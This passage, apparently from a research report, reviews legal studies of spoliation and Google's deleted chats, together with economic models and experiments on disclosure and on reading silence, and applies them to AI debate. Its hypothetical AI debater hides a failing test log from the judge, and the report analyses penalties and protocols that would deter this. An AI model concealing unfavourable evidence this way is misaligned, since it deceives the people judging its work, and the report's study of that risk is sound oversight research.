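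For *Where the Money Goes*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Pace and Zakaras (2012) collected data from eight very large companies on 57 large productions of electronic documents. The median production cost about $1.8 million, and roughly 73% of the spending went on review, mostly paying lawyers to decide which documents were relevant or privileged. The eight companies agreed to share their records, so they are not a random sample, even of big companies. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that most of the money went on reading, much of which software can now do. The 2012 figure is therefore a poor guide to what the same production would cost today, and a worse guide to what it would cost two AI debaters to exchange their files.

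A disclosure duty might save money by removing the need to fight over requests. The federal courts tested this in a pilot for employment cases, where both sides had to hand over a standard set of information at the start. Cantone and Lee (2018), in *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action*, compared the pilot cases with a sample of similar cases and found that the pilot cases had fewer discovery motions but did not end any sooner. In earlier figures from Judicature (2016), 12% of pilot cases had at least one discovery motion, compared with 21% of comparison cases.

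That is decent evidence that automatic disclosure reduces disputes, but weaker evidence that it brings out more of the truth. Workers may have filed fewer motions because employers gave them what they needed, or because receiving an orderly set of documents made them less suspicious. The cases also weren't randomly assigned, so judges who favored early disclosure may have been better at keeping disputes out of court.

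### How often courts punish destroyed evidence

In *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, Lee (2011) looked for disputes over lost or destroyed evidence in 19 federal districts. He searched the electronic dockets of cases filed in 2007 and 2008 for terms such as "spoliation" and "adverse inference", then read the docket of every case he found. Of 131,992 comparable cases, 209 (about one in 630) had a motion in which a party raised spoliation.

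A party asked for sanctions in 153 of the 209 cases. Courts granted the request in 27 cases and denied it in 68. The remaining motions were still pending or never got a ruling, often because the parties settled first. Parties who got a decision won 28% of the time. They did somewhat better when the missing evidence was electronic (20 of 58) than when it was not (7 of 37), although Lee warns against generalising from so few rulings.

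Courts imposed some penalty in 32 cases, including some in which they denied the motion but still made the other side pay costs. They gave the jury an adverse-inference instruction in 14 of the 32, more often than they imposed any other penalty. Only one case ended in a default judgment, and it concerned a physical object.

Courts appear to grant sanctions more often in published decisions than in Lee's figures. Lee compares his results with a study of published orders on electronic discovery by Willoughby and colleagues, who found that courts had granted 230 of 401 requests for sanctions, or 57%. The two studies don't cover quite the same motions, but Lee is not surprised by the gap. A judge who punishes a company for deleting files is likely to write an opinion explaining why, while a routine denial may take up one line on the docket.

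Most accusations of spoliation seem to stay in letters and phone calls between lawyers and never reach the docket. In the 2009 survey, 7.7% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 5% of defendants' lawyers in cases with electronic discovery said that someone had claimed spoliation. Lee converts this to about 3% and 2% of all their cases, more than ten times the rate at which he found spoliation motions.

The disputes that reached a judge came from unusually hard-fought cases. The first mention of spoliation appeared on average 513 days after filing, about twice the length of an average civil case. These cases ended at trial 16.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for civil cases generally. A driver who settled in the eighth month would probably never have got as far as arguing about missing files.

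Lee points out that even when sanctions are rare, a small chance of a severe penalty may rationally change what a company does. This fits the costly over-preservation that the Rules Committee heard about. But Lee and Willging found that only about half of the parties that eventually produced electronic information had suspended deletion. Some of the rest may have had no automatic deletion to switch off, but the figure doesn't seem to show that businesses are terrified of sanctions.

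All of this predates 2015, when Rule 37(e) gained an intent requirement. In Lee's sample, courts imposed sanctions over electronic evidence in 23 cases and gave the adverse-inference instruction in 13 of them. The instruction is probably rarer today, unless parties have responded by bringing only their strongest motions.

### Concealment that leaves no record

A docket records concealment only if someone noticed it, thought it worth a motion and had not yet settled, so Lee's figures can't show that parties rarely destroy evidence.

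Suppose all 27 successful motions involved real concealment. If opponents and courts catch nine concealers out of ten, about 30 parties in those districts concealed evidence. If they catch one in a hundred, 2,700 did, equal to about 2% of the cases. The dockets would look the same either way. Researchers can't calculate the detection rate without knowing how much concealment took place, and nobody has recorded the concealment that succeeded.

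Asking lawyers doesn't solve this, because they can't report that evidence is missing if they have no sign that it exists. More than 60% of the lawyers in the 2009 survey said that disclosure and discovery had produced the right amount of information. The driver's lawyer would have said the same if he had received 999 logs with no gap in the numbering.

Exonerations reveal some of the concealment in criminal cases that worked for years. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2020), a report for the National Registry of Exonerations, reviewed 2,400 US cases in which a convicted person was later cleared. In 44% of them, officials had concealed evidence that favoured the defence. These violations went undetected at the original trial, often even though a defence lawyer was looking for this kind of material.

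The 44% is too high as an estimate of how often officials conceal evidence across all convictions. Finding hidden evidence is one of the main ways to overturn a conviction, so cases that involve it are more likely to enter the registry. The count of cases, however, is too low by an unknown amount, because the registry leaves out innocent prisoners whose hidden evidence is still undiscovered in police files. The report does show that a disclosure duty backed by the US Constitution can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing before the verdict.

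Some states have responded with open-file discovery, which gives the defence access to most of the prosecutor's file instead of leaving the prosecutor to decide what is material under *Brady*. But it doesn't give the defence a witness statement that the police never passed to the prosecutor.

Open files also help only if defence lawyers read them. Turner, Wright and Braun (*Neglected Discovery*, 2024) studied records from the online platforms that Texas prosecutors use to share evidence. They found that in a substantial number of felony cases, defence lawyers never opened any of the electronic material available to them. This finding largely avoids the selection problem, because the software recorded each visit to a file whether or not anybody later complained. However, it does not show how often prosecutors conceal evidence.

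Measuring concealment in the same way would require an independent record of what the sender had. Courts almost never have such a record, but an experimenter has one after giving an AI debater 1,000 logs, one of which records a failure.

### Google's deleted chats

Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours if the "history" setting was off. In its search case against Google, the Justice Department said the company let this continue for nearly four years while it was under federal investigation and fighting several other lawsuits. Google stopped the deletion in February 2023, just before the department filed its motion for sanctions. Google argued that the government should have worked out sooner what was happening.

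Several groups of plaintiffs complained about the same deletion of evidence by Google, so the litigation comes close to a natural experiment in how courts treat missing evidence. All three judges who had ruled by April 2025 criticised Google, but only one told a jury that it could hold the deletion against the company.

| Case | Who decided the facts | What the court did about the chats | Outcome |
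|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games (2023) | A jury | Allowed jurors to infer that the chats were unfavourable | Google lost on all counts |
| Search (2024) | Judge Amit Mehta | Imposed no sanction | Google lost on its search monopoly |
| Advertising technology (2025) | Judge Leonie Brinkema | Imposed no sanction | Google lost on its main ad-tech monopolies |

Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, had sued Google over its Android app store. Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant evidence and called a permissive instruction a "reasonable and proportionate remedy". Legal Dive repeats a newspaper report that he told the jury to assume the missing messages were unfavourable to Google, but a permissive instruction only lets jurors draw that conclusion. After a month-long trial, the jury found for Epic in less than four hours. That speed suggests that jurors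 did not find the case close, so they may not have needed the inference.

In the search case, the Justice Department (2024) asked Judge Mehta to presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google on the purpose and effect of its contracts, that Google's business justifications were pretexts, and that Google intended to maintain its monopoly. It also asked him to stop Google from arguing that the absence of evidence showed there had been nothing to find.

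These requests differ widely in how much the court would have to infer. Presuming an intent to maintain a monopoly comes close to deciding the case, and that is a lot to conclude from missing messages whose subject nobody can check. The last request requires no guess about what the messages said and would only prevent Google from benefiting from the gap it created in the evidence.

Mehta granted none of them. According to PYMNTS, only three pages at the end of his 286-page opinion deal with sanctions. He had already found against Google on the surviving evidence, and the presumptions would not have changed his conclusions. He added that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail.

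The government asked for more in the advertising case, where it wanted Judge Brinkema to presume that the chats were unfavourable to Google on every disputed issue, including how to define the market, according to a press release on Publicnow (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes her ruling on Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules on spoliation. She wrote that this conduct, along with Google's misuse of attorney-client privilege, might well deserve sanctions, but she too had enough evidence to rule against the company without them.

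The courts mostly agreed about the conduct but differed over whether they needed the adverse inference. Judges who decide a case in a long written opinion can see whether the other evidence is enough before they consider sanctions. Donato had to decide what to tell the jury without knowing how it would vote.

The judges' approach makes sense for reaching a correct verdict, but it does little to deter deletion. A company that deleted its chats faces little extra punishment if the surviving evidence is strong enough for it to lose anyway, and the deletion may save it if that evidence is weak. A company that expects this treatment therefore has a reason to delete. The threat of sanctions had some effect, since Google changed its settings when the government was about to file its motion, but by then the older messages were gone.

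In May 2025, advertisers suing Google in New York asked a fourth court for an adverse inference. *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* summarises their request, which relies partly on surviving evidence that employees discussed what to say and on which channel. The advertisers also quote the three earlier judges and argue that two of them declined to draw the inference only because they did not need it. MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025) reports Google's reply that the complaint came too late and that the advertisers could not show that any relevant evidence was lost. The driver would have the same difficulty showing this for log 612.

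### What enforcement depends on outside the argument

Google's opponents did not expose the deletion just by arguing well in front of a judge. They had surviving documents, employees they could question under oath and a court whose orders Google could not ignore. Legal enforcement generally leans on supports of this kind:

- Courts can use contempt powers to fine or jail people who defy them. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dealt with a defendant, Mark Pappas, who had destroyed evidence. The judge held him in civil contempt and said that he could avoid prison by paying the plaintiff's legal costs for the motion. The judge also recommended a default judgment on one claim, a penalty that the defendants themselves accepted was appropriate.
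- Lawyers can lose their licences, so a lawyer may refuse to hide a document even when the client would gain from it. This threat is only as good as its enforcement. Gross and colleagues found that prosecutors faced discipline in only about 4% of the exonerations in which they had committed misconduct.
- Other people keep records. An email that the sender deletes may survive in the recipient's inbox, and a supplier may have its own copy of a test log. A party can often compel outsiders to produce such copies, and a company planning to destroy a document can't always be sure how many exist.
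- Insiders sometimes talk. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who sorted documents for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages about what the company knew of smoking's dangers, and they reached the press in 1994. Concealment in a large organisation usually needs the silence of many people, any of whom may have a conscience or a grudge.
- A losing party can appeal, and courts can sometimes reopen a case when new evidence appears. Many exonerations happened this way, some of them decades after the trial. An appeals court mostly works from the existing record, however, so somebody usually has to find the hidden evidence first.
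- Parties have something to lose. A costs order means little to someone with no money, and a bad reputation means little to someone who will never be in court again. Google has plenty of money and is in court constantly, which is why the New York advertisers could open their request with what three other judges had already said about it.

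## Economic models of when silence reveals unfavourable evidence

Three judges ruled on Google's deleted chats, and only one of them let jurors conclude that the messages would have hurt the company. How strongly missing evidence should count against a party depends partly on probability, and economists have modelled this since around 1980. Their models also predict what a party will volunteer when it knows how others will interpret its silence.

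### Bayes' rule and a missing record

In a simple model, a party has one record that outsiders consider equally likely to help or hurt it. Accidents destroy helpful and harmful records at the same rate, $L$. The party always produces a helpful record that survives, but produces a harmful one only 10% of the time, perhaps because an honest employee happens to handle the request.

The party produces nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the chance that the record was favourable:

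$$P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{L}{L + L + 0.9(1-L)}$$

The numerator is the chance that a favourable record goes missing, which happens only by accident. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that an unfavourable record goes missing, either by accident or because the party hides it.

Suppose half of a party's records are favourable to it, and it discloses all the favourable records that survive accidents but hides 90% of the unfavourable ones. If accidents destroy 5% of records, the probability that a missing record was favourable is 0.05/0.955, or about 5%. If they destroy half, it is 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. The party is equally dishonest in both cases, and gets more benefit of the doubt in the second only because its storage is worse.

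The starting odds matter too. With a 5% loss rate, a reader (a court, jury, buyer or AI debate judge) who began 90% confident that the record was favourable would still be 33% confident after silence.

The same arithmetic supports the Rules Committee's main reason for requiring intent before a court presumes that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable. If the court knows that carelessness destroyed the file, the hidden records drop out of the formula, and the chance that the file was favourable is $L/2L$, or 50%, which was the court's starting estimate. If the court knows that the party hid the file, that chance falls to zero in this model, because nobody hides a helpful record. In practice, people sometimes delete files without reading them, so a court should put the chance slightly above zero.

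The court often knows neither. With a 5% loss rate, about 90% of silences in the example come from concealment. So when a file goes missing from reliable storage, that reliability is evidence of intent.

This calculation assumes the party's behaviour is fixed. But a party that expects the reader to count silence heavily against it may produce a mildly harmful record, which gives the reader reason to judge the remaining silences even more harshly.

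### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found that, under strict conditions, every party discloses because the reader assumes the worst about any party that stays silent. Economists call this result unravelling.

A simple version measures evidence by how likely it makes the party's claim. Evidence at 0 disproves the claim, evidence at 1 proves it, and every value in between is equally likely. The party wants the reader to think its claim is as likely as possible. At first the reader might assume that a silent party has average evidence, 0.5. Then every party with evidence above 0.5 does better by disclosing it. The parties still silent have evidence between 0 and 0.5, which averages 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose as well. The average falls to 0.125, then to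 0.0625, and so on until only a party with the worst possible evidence has nothing to gain by disclosing it. A reader who can work out where these rounds lead will assume the worst from the beginning, so the parties don't have to go through them.

Milgrom's proof is more general. He models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, and a buyer who decides how much to buy. The salesman could always disclose everything, so he only makes reports that leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. This means the buyer's estimates are never too low. Because a rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, they can never be too high either, so the salesman's reports conceal nothing that matters to the purchase.

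The jury in *Armory v Delamirie* treated the goldsmith the same way when it valued the missing jewel as the finest that would fit the socket. The case nearly met the conditions for unravelling, which are hard to meet in full.

The party must be unable to fake its evidence. If a carmaker could forge a passing log, producing one would prove nothing. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might prevent such faking.

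A cost of disclosure can also prevent full unravelling. If disclosing costs a party 0.1 on the same scale, a party with evidence at 0.2 gains nothing by doing so. It would end up with 0.1 after the cost, and if it stayed silent the reader would still give it 0.1, the average of everything between 0 and 0.2. Parties therefore conceal everything below 0.2, even though the reader knows that they have evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive a cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because the reader then infers something so bad from silence that even a party with poor evidence does better by disclosing.

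For silence to reveal unfavourable evidence, the reader must know what evidence the party has. Few real readers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, do so.

Finally, the reader must be sceptical and must know which way the party wants to push the verdict, so that it can tell what the worst case is. In a debate, the assigned sides give the reader this knowledge, but they don't make it sceptical. Milgrom notes that his game also has an outcome in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman says nothing useful. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, but whether real readers are sceptical enough is a question for experiments.

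### When the party may have nothing to disclose

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that the reader knows what the party has. In his model, the party holds no evidence with probability $q$, and it can't prove that it has none. A party that holds evidence can disclose it or pretend to have none.

The party will disclose evidence above some threshold $t$ and conceal the rest. Two groups are then silent. Parties with no evidence make up a share $q$ of all cases, and the reader's best estimate for them is the overall average, ½. Parties that conceal make up a share $(1-q)t$, and their evidence averages $t/2$. The reader can't tell the groups apart, so its estimate after silence is the weighted average:

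$$s = \frac{q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\,t \cdot \tfrac{t}{2}}{q + (1-q)\,t}$$

A party exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so $s = t$. Multiplying out gives $(1-q)t^2 + 2qt - q = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

If the chance $q$ that the party holds nothing is 10%, the threshold is 0.24, so the party conceals the worst 24% of the evidence it might hold. The share of cases that end in silence is exactly $\sqrt{q}$, or about 32%. In fewer than a third of those cases, the party is silent because it holds nothing.

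Better record-keeping helps less than one might expect because the disclosure threshold depends on the square root of the chance of having no evidence. Cutting that chance from 10% to 1% lowers the threshold only from 0.24 to 0.09. At 1%, nine silences in ten are concealment, but one in ten is innocent, so the reader still can't treat any particular silence as proof of the worst.

In Dye's model, a party either has evidence or does not. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) extends the model to parties that may hold any mixture of evidence. Rappoport proves that the more evidence a reader expects a party to have, the worse the reader will think of every incomplete disclosure, whatever the reader's goals. He connects this result to research on a "CSI effect", in which jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence,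 presumably because they expect the prosecution to have more.

A party therefore wants the reader to think it holds little evidence. This gives the carmaker from the earlier sections a reason to describe its servers as unreliable, whether or not they are. In Dye's model, unreliable servers would not help the carmaker on average if the reader knew how unreliable they were, because the reader's estimates average ½ whatever the value of $q$. The carmaker gains when the court overestimates how often its logs go missing, so a court should ask for evidence about the storage system before it accepts that a file was lost.

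Bertomeu and colleagues treat Dye's model as a special case of a broader model, in which each party has its own disclosure cost that only it knows. A party without evidence is like one with an infinite cost. They fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which would not happen if they all followed a single fixed threshold. The threshold is better understood as a tendency from which some parties depart.

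### How penalties change what a party conceals

A penalty for concealment makes silence less attractive. In January 2015, for example, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

Let $k$ be the penalty that a party expects if it conceals evidence, on the same 0-to-1 scale. A party at the threshold gets $t$ by disclosing and $s - k$ by staying silent, so now $s = t + k$. Substituting this into the formula for $s$ gives

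$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)\,t^2 + \big[q + (1-q)k\big]\,t - q\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - k\right) = 0$$

The table shows the solutions when the party has a 10% chance of holding nothing.

| Expected penalty | Party conceals evidence below | Reader's estimate after silence | Share of silences that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 61% |
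| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

Disclosure becomes complete at a penalty of 0.5, whatever the value of $q$. When everyone who has evidence discloses it, only parties without evidence stay silent, so the reader assigns them the average value, 0.5. A party with evidence worth 0 could therefore gain 0.5 by staying silent, and the penalty has to cancel that gain.

Penalties and adverse inferences are partial substitutes. As the penalty rises, a larger share of the remaining silences is innocent, so the reader should draw a weaker adverse inference from silence. At a penalty of 0.5, the reader should draw none. A court that imposed heavy penalties and also told jurors to presume the worst about missing records would mostly punish parties whose records were missing through bad luck.

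The table gives the expected penalty, which is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If courts catch one concealer in ten, an expected penalty of 0.5 requires an actual penalty of 5, or five times the difference between certain defeat and certain victory. If they catch one in a hundred, the actual penalty has to be 50. Nobody knows the real detection rate, so we can't say whether existing sanctions are large enough.

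*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when the penalty for concealment is fixed, a party that cares more about the verdict will conceal more. A fine that deters a small company from hiding evidence in a minor dispute may do little to deter a large one defending its main product.

### What an opponent adds

So far the reader has faced one party. Lawyers often argue that a second party with opposite interests will bring out whatever the first leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines this argument in theory. A sophisticated reader who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because scepticism alone can lead a party to disclose the facts. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed reader, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are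 sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the reader's need for sophistication and prior knowledge, because any fact that would change the reader's mind helps one side, and that side will produce it. As with the pixel game in the original debate paper, this works only if both sides have the facts.

In the case between full access and no access, either side may have found the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues show that two opposed parties then each disclose less than they would alone, even when disclosure is free. Each side's silence looks less suspicious because the missing evidence might equally be something the other side is hiding.

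In the uniform example, if each side has an independent 90% chance of holding the evidence, each conceals everything on the half of the scale unfavourable to it, so the first party's threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.5. The reader is still better off, because the side the evidence favours will disclose it if it can. The reader therefore sees the evidence 90% of the time, compared with 68% when there is only one party. This benefit comes almost entirely from the opponent's access to the evidence. If the opponent has just a 10% chance of holding it, the first party's threshold is 0.25, almost the same as with no opponent, and the reader sees evidence below that threshold only 10% of the time.

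The main results of Kartik and colleagues concern parties with different evidence about the same question. Each party may or may not hold evidence, and given the true answer, what one holds is independent of what the other holds. When disclosure is free and concealment carries no penalty, having an opponent does not change a party's threshold for disclosing, but the reader gains the opponent's evidence.

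A penalty changes this. In the table above, with a penalty of 0.1, a party at the threshold has evidence worth 0.15, but the reader gives it 0.25 if it says nothing. Silence therefore gains it 0.10, which just offsets the penalty. But the party expects its opponent's evidence to pull the reader's estimate, on average, from 0.25 towards its own estimate of 0.15. This reduces the gain from silence, so the party discloses more. Its opponent then faces a better-informed reader and discloses more too.

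A cost of disclosure has the opposite effect. If disclosure costs 0.1, a party conceals everything below 0.35, and the reader again rates a silent party at 0.25. The party at the threshold is now better than the reader thinks. It expects the opponent's evidence to correct the reader's low opinion, so it stays silent and avoids the cost.

Suppose a second source proves the truth half the time and otherwise adds nothing. It halves the expected gap between what a silent party deserves and what the reader gives it, which has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the penalty or the cost.

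| | Conceals below, alone | Conceals below, with the second source |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or cost | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Penalty of 0.1 for concealing | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Cost of 0.1 for disclosing | 0.35 | 0.49 |

When disclosure is costly, adding a second party can leave the reader worse off, because the evidence the first party stops disclosing can outweigh what the second contributes. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the reader estimates the probability that a claim is true, and its loss is the squared error. Without any evidence, it would estimate 0.5 and lose 0.25. Each party has an 80% chance of holding evidence, which comes in four strengths, and disclosure costs 0.36. With one party, the reader loses 0.1864 on average, because the party discloses both kinds of evidence that favour it. With two opposed parties, each discloses only the kind that proves its case, and the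 reader loses 0.19 on average. Raising the disclosure cost slightly, to 0.38, can return the reader's loss to the level with one party.

The difference between 0.1864 and 0.19 is small, and a cost of 0.36 is very large for a total stake of 1. The example proves that a second party can make the reader worse off, but it gives no reason to think this is common. It does give a reason to prefer AI debaters to litigants, since an AI system can copy a file almost for free, though disclosure would still be costly if the file contained trade secrets or personal data.

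The effects of penalties and costs also hold for the first speaker when the parties speak in turn, as debaters do. But the model assumes that each party wants to raise the reader's probability as much as possible and values every percentage point equally. A debater rewarded only for winning cares instead about which verdict the judge reaches. Kartik and colleagues say that their results on penalties and costs may not hold in that case. A debate could fit the model better if the judge stated a probability and the debaters were rewarded in proportion to it.

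### Compulsory discovery and settlement

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, so parties also disclose evidence to influence each other. *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell, 1989) models a lawsuit in which only the plaintiff knows how much a court would award. Plaintiffs with strong cases reveal this and settle for more, while those with weaker cases stay silent and also settle.

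Disclosure costs nothing in this model, yet unravelling stops partway. To avoid the expense of a trial, the defendant may offer silent plaintiffs enough to satisfy even the strongest of them, who then has no reason to disclose. The weaker ones receive the same offer, which is more than their cases are worth. Compulsory discovery would let the defendant tell the silent plaintiffs apart and make each a separate offer.

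Sobel's *An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (1989) models a lawsuit in which both sides have private information. The plaintiff knows how badly she was hurt, and the defendant knows how careless he was. The defendant makes an offer, the plaintiff can reply with a demand, and they go to trial if he rejects the demand. Sobel compares bargaining with and without a rule that forces the defendant to reveal his information before she makes her demand.

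If disclosure has any cost, the defendant never volunteers his information, even when the information favours him. The plaintiff makes the last demand, so she captures all the savings from avoiding a trial. A defendant with a strong case therefore gets no more by proving it early than he would at trial. If the plaintiff assumes the worst because he is silent, he can reject her demand and let the trial reveal the truth.

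Compulsory disclosure makes trials less frequent, helps plaintiffs and hurts defendants. For instance, if half of all plaintiffs have serious injuries and a trial costs as much as good evidence is worth, at most 25% of disputes go to trial with compulsory disclosure, and at least 25% go to trial without it. But when disclosure is very expensive, a plaintiff with no real injury can use the threat of it to extract a settlement.

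Sobel warns that most of his results depend strongly on the details of the bargaining, especially on who speaks last. The more important limit for AI debate is that his court learns all the private information at trial, so discovery saves the cost of finding the truth but does not affect whether the court finds it. An AI debate has no later trial to reveal what a debater withheld. Compulsory disclosure is therefore more valuable in a debate than Sobel's results suggest, and a debater can gain more by hiding unfavourable evidence.

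### Legal advice and the habit of showing little

*Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) models how lawyers help clients decide which evidence to disclose. Each party may hold a piece of evidence, but only the court and the lawyers know how strong the case is in law, so a party without a lawyer can't be sure whether its evidence will help.

Free legal advice does not change the verdict if lawyers simply disclose whatever evidence helps their client. A party without a lawyer makes mistakes, but it withholds helpful evidence only when it would have won anyway, and reveals harmful evidence only when it would have lost anyway.

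A lawyer can change the outcome by sometimes withholding *favourable* evidence that the client doesn't need. If the court knows that this lawyer often presents nothing, it has less reason to suspect that the lawyer is hiding something when the evidence is harmful. Che and Severinov show that this strategy always makes verdicts less accurate in their model. The strategy works only if the court believes the lawyer follows it. That takes a reputation built over many trials, because the lawyer would be tempted to show the helpful evidence in each case.

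An AI debater might acquire a habit of withholding even favourable evidence more easily than a lawyer would. Training fixes its behaviour across thousands of debates, and the judge may learn what to expect from it. If debater A shows only a few dozen logs even when every test passed, an incomplete set no longer suggests that A is hiding failures. Developers could prevent this by requiring complete disclosure every time, even when it seems pointless.

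In Che and Severinov's model, charging for legal advice can make the court more accurate. A party with no evidence hires a lawyer partly to show that its silence is innocent, because a party with moderately bad evidence would do better to disclose it and save the fee. The court can then be harsher on silent parties without lawyers. The game also has a second outcome, in which nobody hires a lawyer and the fee has no effect.

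Their result on the burden of proof is easier to apply. The more likely it is that only one party has the evidence, the more the court should hold silence against that party. That party then discloses more, and its opponent discloses less. The Equality Act shifts the burden to employers for similar reasons. In a debate about the test logs, the same principle puts the burden on A.

### Debater A and the 1,000 logs

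The judge knows that there were 1,000 tests. A produces 999 passing logs and says that an accident destroyed the other one. Before seeing any logs, the judge thought it equally likely that one test had failed or that none had. As before, A hides a failing log 90% of the time. If accidents destroy a fraction $\ell$ of logs, the odds that the missing log recorded a failure are

$$\frac{\ell + 0.9(1-\ell)}{1000\,\ell}$$

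The denominator includes the 1,000 because, if every test passed, accidentally losing any one of the logs would leave the same kind of gap. The chance that the missing log recorded a failure is only 47% if the loss rate is one in 1,000, but 90% if it is one in 10,000 and 99% if it is one in 100,000. At a loss rate of one in 1,000, a set of 1,000 logs has a 63% chance of losing at least one by accident. The judge can draw a strong inference about a large collection only if the storage is extremely reliable, so backups would do more to expose A than a more suspicious judge would.

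If the judge doesn't know how many tests there were, A can renumber the logs and say that it ran 999. Milgrom suggested studying cases where nobody else can verify how much evidence a party has, but left the problem open. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a version of it. A hedge fund shows investors its trading record but can hide when trading began, so it can leave out early losses. The investors still suspect that there was more, however long a record the fund shows.

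Jiang's fund can cut off only the beginning of its record, so it can't remove one bad week from the middle. Under the same restriction, A could hide log 612 only by also hiding the 611 logs before it, which would leave 388. To hide a failure in the last test, A would have to withhold the entire record. A debate protocol could impose this restriction by linking each log to the one before it, but someone would have to ensure that A couldn't rebuild the chain.

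How much the judge can read also matters. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's facts, the salesman will report the most favourable ones. The buyer can conclude only that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported. So if the judge can read 20 logs and A picks them, A will pick 20 passes, and the judge will learn only that at least 20 of the 1,000 tests passed. Letting the judge pick at random would be only slightly better. A program that reads all 1,000 logs and counts the failures would remove this limit without the need for an expert opponent, provided A has handed over the full set.

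Penalties are harder to get right. If A is defending the claim that no test failed, disclosing log 612 means losing the debate. If concealment wins half the time and the developers catch it once in 100 debates, the penalty has to be worth more than 50 wins to deter it. Losing a debate deprives A of only one win, so the developers would need a separate and much larger penalty in training, or far better detection. They could also reward A for admitting the failure. If A earned 0.4 of a win for doing so, concealment would gain it only 0.1 of a win, and a penalty worth more than 10 wins would be enough.

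B can't see the logs, but it may be able to find the fault by running the software. The results of Kartik and colleagues imply that B's tests would give the judge more evidence either way, but would make A more willing to disclose log 612 only if A also expected a penalty for hiding it.

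## Experiments on how people disclose evidence and read silence

Milgrom's result depends on a sceptical reader. Laboratory games can test that condition separately from the others, because the experimenter can prevent lying, make disclosure free and tell the reader that the other player definitely has the evidence. If players still conceal a lot of evidence, the explanation must lie in how people reason about silence.

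### Guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game of this kind. One player, the sender, gets a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender either shows the number to another player, the receiver, or sends a blank message, and cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. If $n$ is the number and $g$ is the guess, the players earn

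$$\text{sender: } 110 - 20\,|5-g|^{1.4} \qquad \text{receiver: } 110 - 20\,|n-g|^{1.4}$$

The receiver therefore wants to be accurate, and the sender wants a high guess whatever the number is. The sender earns 110 points if the receiver guesses 5, earns 17 if the guess is 2, and loses 29 if the guess is 1. In theory, every sender whose number is 2 or higher shows it, and receivers guess 1 when they see a blank.

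Jin and colleagues found that senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more.

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) reports an experiment at the University of Nottingham that used the same payoffs. In one version, 34 senders each played 30 rounds, with a different receiver each round. In another, two senders competed for one receiver's attention.

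| Number held | Shown by a single sender | Shown by competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Single senders sent a blank 42% of the time, more than double the theoretical maximum of 20%. The numbers they hid averaged 1.85, but receivers guessed 2.29, so a sender with a 2 usually gained a little by hiding it. A sender with a 3 lost by hiding it, because showing it earned 57 points and a guess of 2.29 earned only about 29. Senders with a 3 still hid it 29% of the time, so senders' mistakes also kept evidence from the receivers.

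Every five rounds, Sheth asked receivers how often they thought senders showed each number, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what they should have guessed for a blank given those beliefs. The result averaged 1.99. Receivers underestimated how often senders showed middling numbers, much as a court might overestimate how often a carmaker loses its logs. They also guessed higher than their own beliefs justified, which accounts for most of the gap between 1.85 and 2.29.

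Receivers who solved at least one of three short reasoning puzzles had beliefs that were almost half a point more accurate. Scoring high on a scepticism questionnaire made no reliable difference. Developers who want judges to read silence well should probably test the judges' reasoning instead of asking whether they are sceptical.

### Learning what silence means

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback. Receivers who repeatedly learn what the blanks concealed can notice that the hidden numbers are mostly low, without reasoning about the sender's incentives.

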